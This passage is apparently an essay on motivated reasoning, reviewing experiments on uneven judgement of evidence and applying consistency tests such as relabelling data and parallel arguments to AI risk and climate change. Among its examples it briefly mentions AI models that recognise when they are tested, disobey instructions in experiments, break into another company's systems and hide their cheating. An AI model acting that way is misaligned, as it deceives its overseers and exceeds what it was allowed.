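The least knowledgeable students usually gave more even ratings. Taber and Lodge think this was because they lacked the motivation and knowledge to defend their views, not because they were fairer people. If they are right, knowing a lot about AI or the climate doesn't protect people from judging evidence unevenly, and may make it easier to do.

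Taber and Lodge measured students' views before and after the tasks. They found that views became more extreme among the most knowledgeable students and among those who had rated the arguments most unevenly. But every student did the same tasks, so these experiments also lacked a comparison group that read something else.

### How large is the effect?

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 American experiments, with 18,815 participants in total. In each, people judged closely matched information that favoured either their own political side or the other. The average correlation between which side the information favoured and how favourably people judged it was 0.245. If people approved of half the items overall, that would be like approving of 62% of the items that favoured their side and 38% of those that favoured the other.

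The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could be due to chance. It was about as large for scientific evidence as for other information, but varied widely between experiments, from almost nothing to about 0.7. It averaged 0.139 in the nine unpublished experiments and 0.266 in the published ones, so the overall figure may be somewhat too high, although another check for publication bias showed no sign of it.

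In one of the experiments, Dan Kahan of Yale gave people a short reasoning test, then told some that believers in climate change do better on it and others that doubters do. Liberals and conservatives both thought more highly of the test when told that people they agreed with score higher, and by similar amounts.

Most people can see that their opponents judge evidence unevenly. Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a psychology website how biased the average Democrat and the average Republican were. Democrats and Republicans each said the other party was much more biased.

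### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

Readers should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts something they have good reason to believe. If a thermometer reads 50 °C for a healthy child, we assume the thermometer is wrong.

In 1993, Jonathan Koehler studied whether people judge evidence unevenly, using graduate students in science and working scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. The students and the scientists both rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. Koehler concluded that this might be defensible under Bayes' rule, but he also gave reasons for scientists not to judge research that way.

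Suppose a woman is 90% sure that the death penalty doesn't deter murder. She reads a study that she thinks has an 80% chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one is equally likely to find that the death penalty deters murder or that it doesn't. If the study agrees with her, the chance that it is sound rises to 88%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 44%. So she should trust a study much less if it disagrees with her, even if its methods look the same.

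But the unwelcome study should still lower her confidence from 90% to 50%. People can easily make the mistake of counting their prior belief twice. If she marks the study down to 44% because of its result before working out how far it should move her, she will end up at 78%.

Two reasonable people can change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that this is consistent with Bayes' rule when people start with different beliefs about how the evidence came about. For example, a company might announce that its new AI model has passed every safety test. Someone who trusts the tests will worry less, but someone who thinks only a model that can tell when it is being tested could pass them all will worry more.

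This makes the experiments harder to interpret. In the interview *How does your identity influence what you believe*, the psychologist Ben Tappin considers whether supposed effects of political loyalty come from "plain old boring prior beliefs". *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, which he wrote with Pennycook and Rand, argues that the usual experimental designs often can't establish the cause. Researchers can randomly assign the result a person sees but not her politics, and liberals and conservatives have heard different facts as well as wanting different things.

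The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost similarly objected that the 51 experiments measured rational updating rather than bias. Ditto's group published a reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), but had already conceded part of the point in the original paper. A voter who likes a policy more when her own party proposes it may be treating the party's support as reasonable evidence that the policy is good. Asking people to rate a study's quality, rather than whether its conclusion is true, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

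The same question arises about climate change. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group to which Kahan belongs, attributes polarized opinion about it to reasoning tied to people's group loyalties. Druckman and McGrath (2018) say the evidence for motivated reasoning is less clear than people think, because Democrats and Republicans may simply disagree about which information is credible. A man who distrusts climate scientists could then be treating their reports sensibly, given that distrust. It would still be fair to ask why he distrusts them, and whether he distrusts other scientists for the same reason.

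### What would count as bias?

The clearest evidence of bias would come from a consistency test using two results that are equally surprising but not equally unwelcome. Suppose someone gives each of two findings a 10% chance of being true, but would hate one to be true and doesn't care about the other. If she uses only her prior beliefs, she should be equally suspicious of a study that reports either. If she is harsher about the one she would hate, her wishes are affecting her judgement.

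Researchers can also ask people to judge a study's methods before showing them the results. A result that conflicts with someone's prior beliefs gives her reason to suspect a hidden mistake, but not to think less of the study's random selection of subjects. Koehler found that scientists' beliefs affected their ratings of such specific details less than their overall verdicts, which suggests that some of the unevenness was reasonable.

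Ditto and colleagues describe a problem with all such research. To make people want a different answer, experimenters have to tell them something different, and that information might itself explain why their judgement changes. The experiments therefore show that people judge evidence unevenly, but we can't tell from them exactly how much of this is bias.

### Imagining the opposite result

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a remedy in two experiments with 150 people. One reused the death penalty studies. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have given the same rating if exactly the same study had supported the other side. Asking that question corrected the unevenness more than the instruction to be fair did. In the other experiment, participants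 formed an impression of a stranger's personality, and prompting them to consider the opposite possibility helped there too.

Taber and Lodge's students also failed to be even-handed when told to be. People who think they are already fair will probably not change anything when asked to be fair. Asking how they would have judged the evidence if it had shown the opposite result gives them a specific task, and their answer may surprise them.

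The remedy has only been shown to make judgements more even, and more even judgements aren't always more accurate. For example, a physicist should be harder on a paper announcing a perpetual motion machine than on one reporting that another attempt has failed. It is safer to judge the methods while imagining the opposite result, and then to take prior beliefs into account once. Some scientific journals do something similar by deciding whether to accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results.

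### Taking the label off

Someone who imagines the opposite result still knows which result she wants. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding what the evidence is about.

In *A blind expert test of contrarian claims about climate data*, Lewandowsky, Ballard and colleagues (2016) rewrote claims about the climate as statements about economic or population figures. Some claims came from people who deny global warming or the human part in it, and others from mainstream climate scientists. Economists and statisticians judged the statements without knowing that the numbers came from the climate. According to the website Skeptical Science, the experts found the mainstream statements more accurate in every case, and most of the contrarian ones incorrect or misleading.

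In an earlier study, Lewandowsky showed economists global temperature data labelled as agricultural output. The economists thought it "misleading and ill-informed" to say that the rise had paused, a claim contrarians often made about warming at the time.

Relabelling data is a very direct way to test consistency, because the numbers and the reasoning stay the same. If a man accepts from a graph that warming has stopped, but rejects the same claim when the graph is labelled as wheat, he has to explain why temperature is different. Comparing AI with climate change is a less direct test, because the two subjects differ in so many ways that a doubter can always look for a relevant difference.

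He may have an explanation, since a label can carry real information. Someone who knows the physics of carbon dioxide has a reason to expect temperatures to keep rising. An economist looking at data labelled "agricultural output" doesn't have that reason. The blind test can show whether a sentence describes the data fairly, but not what caused the trend or whether it will continue. It also covers only the claims the researchers selected.

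A reader could try this with AI by taking METR's figures for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, relabeling them as a company's sales, and asking a statistician whether they will keep doubling for another five years. The statistician would probably say no, because companies run out of customers. That answer could prompt the reader to ask whether AI developers will run out of something too, such as chips, data or money, which the reader might not have considered after seeing only the AI version.

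### Parallel arguments

John Cook, who founded Skeptical Science, recommends answering bad arguments about the climate with parallel arguments. In 2018, he and two philosophers, Peter Ellerton and David Kinkead, examined 42 common contrarian claims to find the errors in their reasoning. One familiar claim is that the climate changed naturally before people existed, so people can't be changing it now. A parallel argument would be that lightning started forest fires before there were campers, so campers can't start them. A listener can see the error in this without knowing anything about the atmosphere.

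There is some evidence that the approach works. In a 2017 experiment, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker showed people a misleading petition in which thousands of supposed experts reject human-caused warming. Some participants had first read a warning about fake experts, illustrated with an old cigarette advertisement that claimed the approval of thousands of doctors. The warning neutralised the petition's effect. But it also explained the trick directly, so we can't tell how much the cigarette parallel contributed.

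Parallel arguments are just as useful against weak reasoning about AI. "No AI has ever permanently escaped human control, so none ever will" has the same flaw as "I have never died, so I never will." If "Nobody can prove that this system is safe, so it is dangerous" were sound, every bridge would be dangerous, because nobody can prove that a bridge is safe either. But a parallel must have the same flaw as the original argument, or it only makes the other person look silly. Someone who says that AI systems are too limited to escape control has given a cause that might really prevent it, so the parallel with never having died doesn't apply.

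### Do the two worries go together?

In Pew Research Center surveys, Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to call climate change a major threat, but the two parties are about equally concerned about AI. Whatever makes Republicans doubt climate change doesn't seem to make them relaxed about AI. If people applied their grounds for doubt consistently, we might expect those who worry about climate change to worry more about AI as well, but American opinion only weakly supports this.

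These averages for large groups don't show whether the same people hold both worries. The Pew questions about AI also mostly concern its growing use in daily life, which people can dislike without expecting a catastrophe. A better survey would measure each person's views on both AI catastrophe and climate collapse and report how closely the two correlate.

Even that wouldn't measure consistency very well. Anxious people might worry about both risks for no particular reason, and someone who worries about only one might have found a relevant difference. To test for consistency, researchers would have to ask about the reasons. They could give all participants the same description of the models, then show half of them the statement "These forecasts rest on computer models that nobody can fully check" as an objection to a warning about AI, and show the other half the same statement as an objection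 to a warning about the climate. Both groups would rate how strong the objection is. This would apply the designs that Ditto and colleagues reviewed to AI and climate change.

### Trying it on yourself

The experiments suggest a procedure that anyone can use on a doubt or a belief:

1. Write down your reason as a general rule that doesn't mention the subject.
2. Ask whether you would change your mind at all if the reason went away. If not, look for your real reason and start again.
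3. Choose a comparison claim that is about as extreme and that you feel differently about.
4. Imagine the same evidence with the opposite result, or with the label removed, and ask whether you would judge it the same way.
5. If you find a relevant difference, write that down as a rule too, and try it on a third case.
6. Change whichever of your views has the least support, and note by how much.

Suppose a man dismisses laboratory experiments in which AI models disobey instructions, on the rule that behaviour in an artificial test is no evidence about the real world. This seems to be his real reason, since he became more worried when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. For comparison, he picks the claim that hotter summers will damage harvests, which he believes partly because of experiments in which researchers heat small plots of crops. The two claims are a fair match because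 neither is about the end of the world.

Then he imagines that the models had obeyed every instruction. He admits that he would have quoted this as good news, so he can't really think such experiments tell us nothing. He looks for a difference and finds that wheat doesn't know it is in an experiment, while a model may be able to tell. His new rule is that tests are less informative when the subject can recognise them. It seems right when he tries it on drivers who slow down for speed cameras. But those drivers behave better when they know they are watched, so the rule gives him more reason to distrust good results than bad ones. On the other hand, a model might break the rules in a test because it treats the situation as a game.

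He ends up saying that the experiments on AI models show "less than experiments on crops do", instead of "nothing". That hardly changes his view of AI catastrophe, because the AI experiments were only evidence that models sometimes disobey.

A woman is 90% sure that people will lose control of AI within ten years, because the length of tasks it can do keeps doubling. Her rule is that a steep trend that has lasted for years will continue and lead where it seems to be going. She would be less worried if the trend stopped, so it is a real reason for her belief. She also expects climate change to bring down civilisation, and she thinks people who put their hopes in solar power are naive. Yet the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and her rule implies that cheap solar power will soon end most emissions from burning coal and gas.

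With the labels removed, she can't say why one curve deserves more trust than the other. The difference she finds is that cheap panels don't close coal plants by themselves, because governments and electricity companies also have to act. The general rule is that a trend is evidence only about what it measures, and this applies to her own belief too. Longer tasks are a sign of growing capability, but she needs other evidence that AI systems would resist control and that people would fail to stop them. She has some, including the agents that tried to hide their cheating, but that evidence alone isn't enough for her to defend anything close to 90%.
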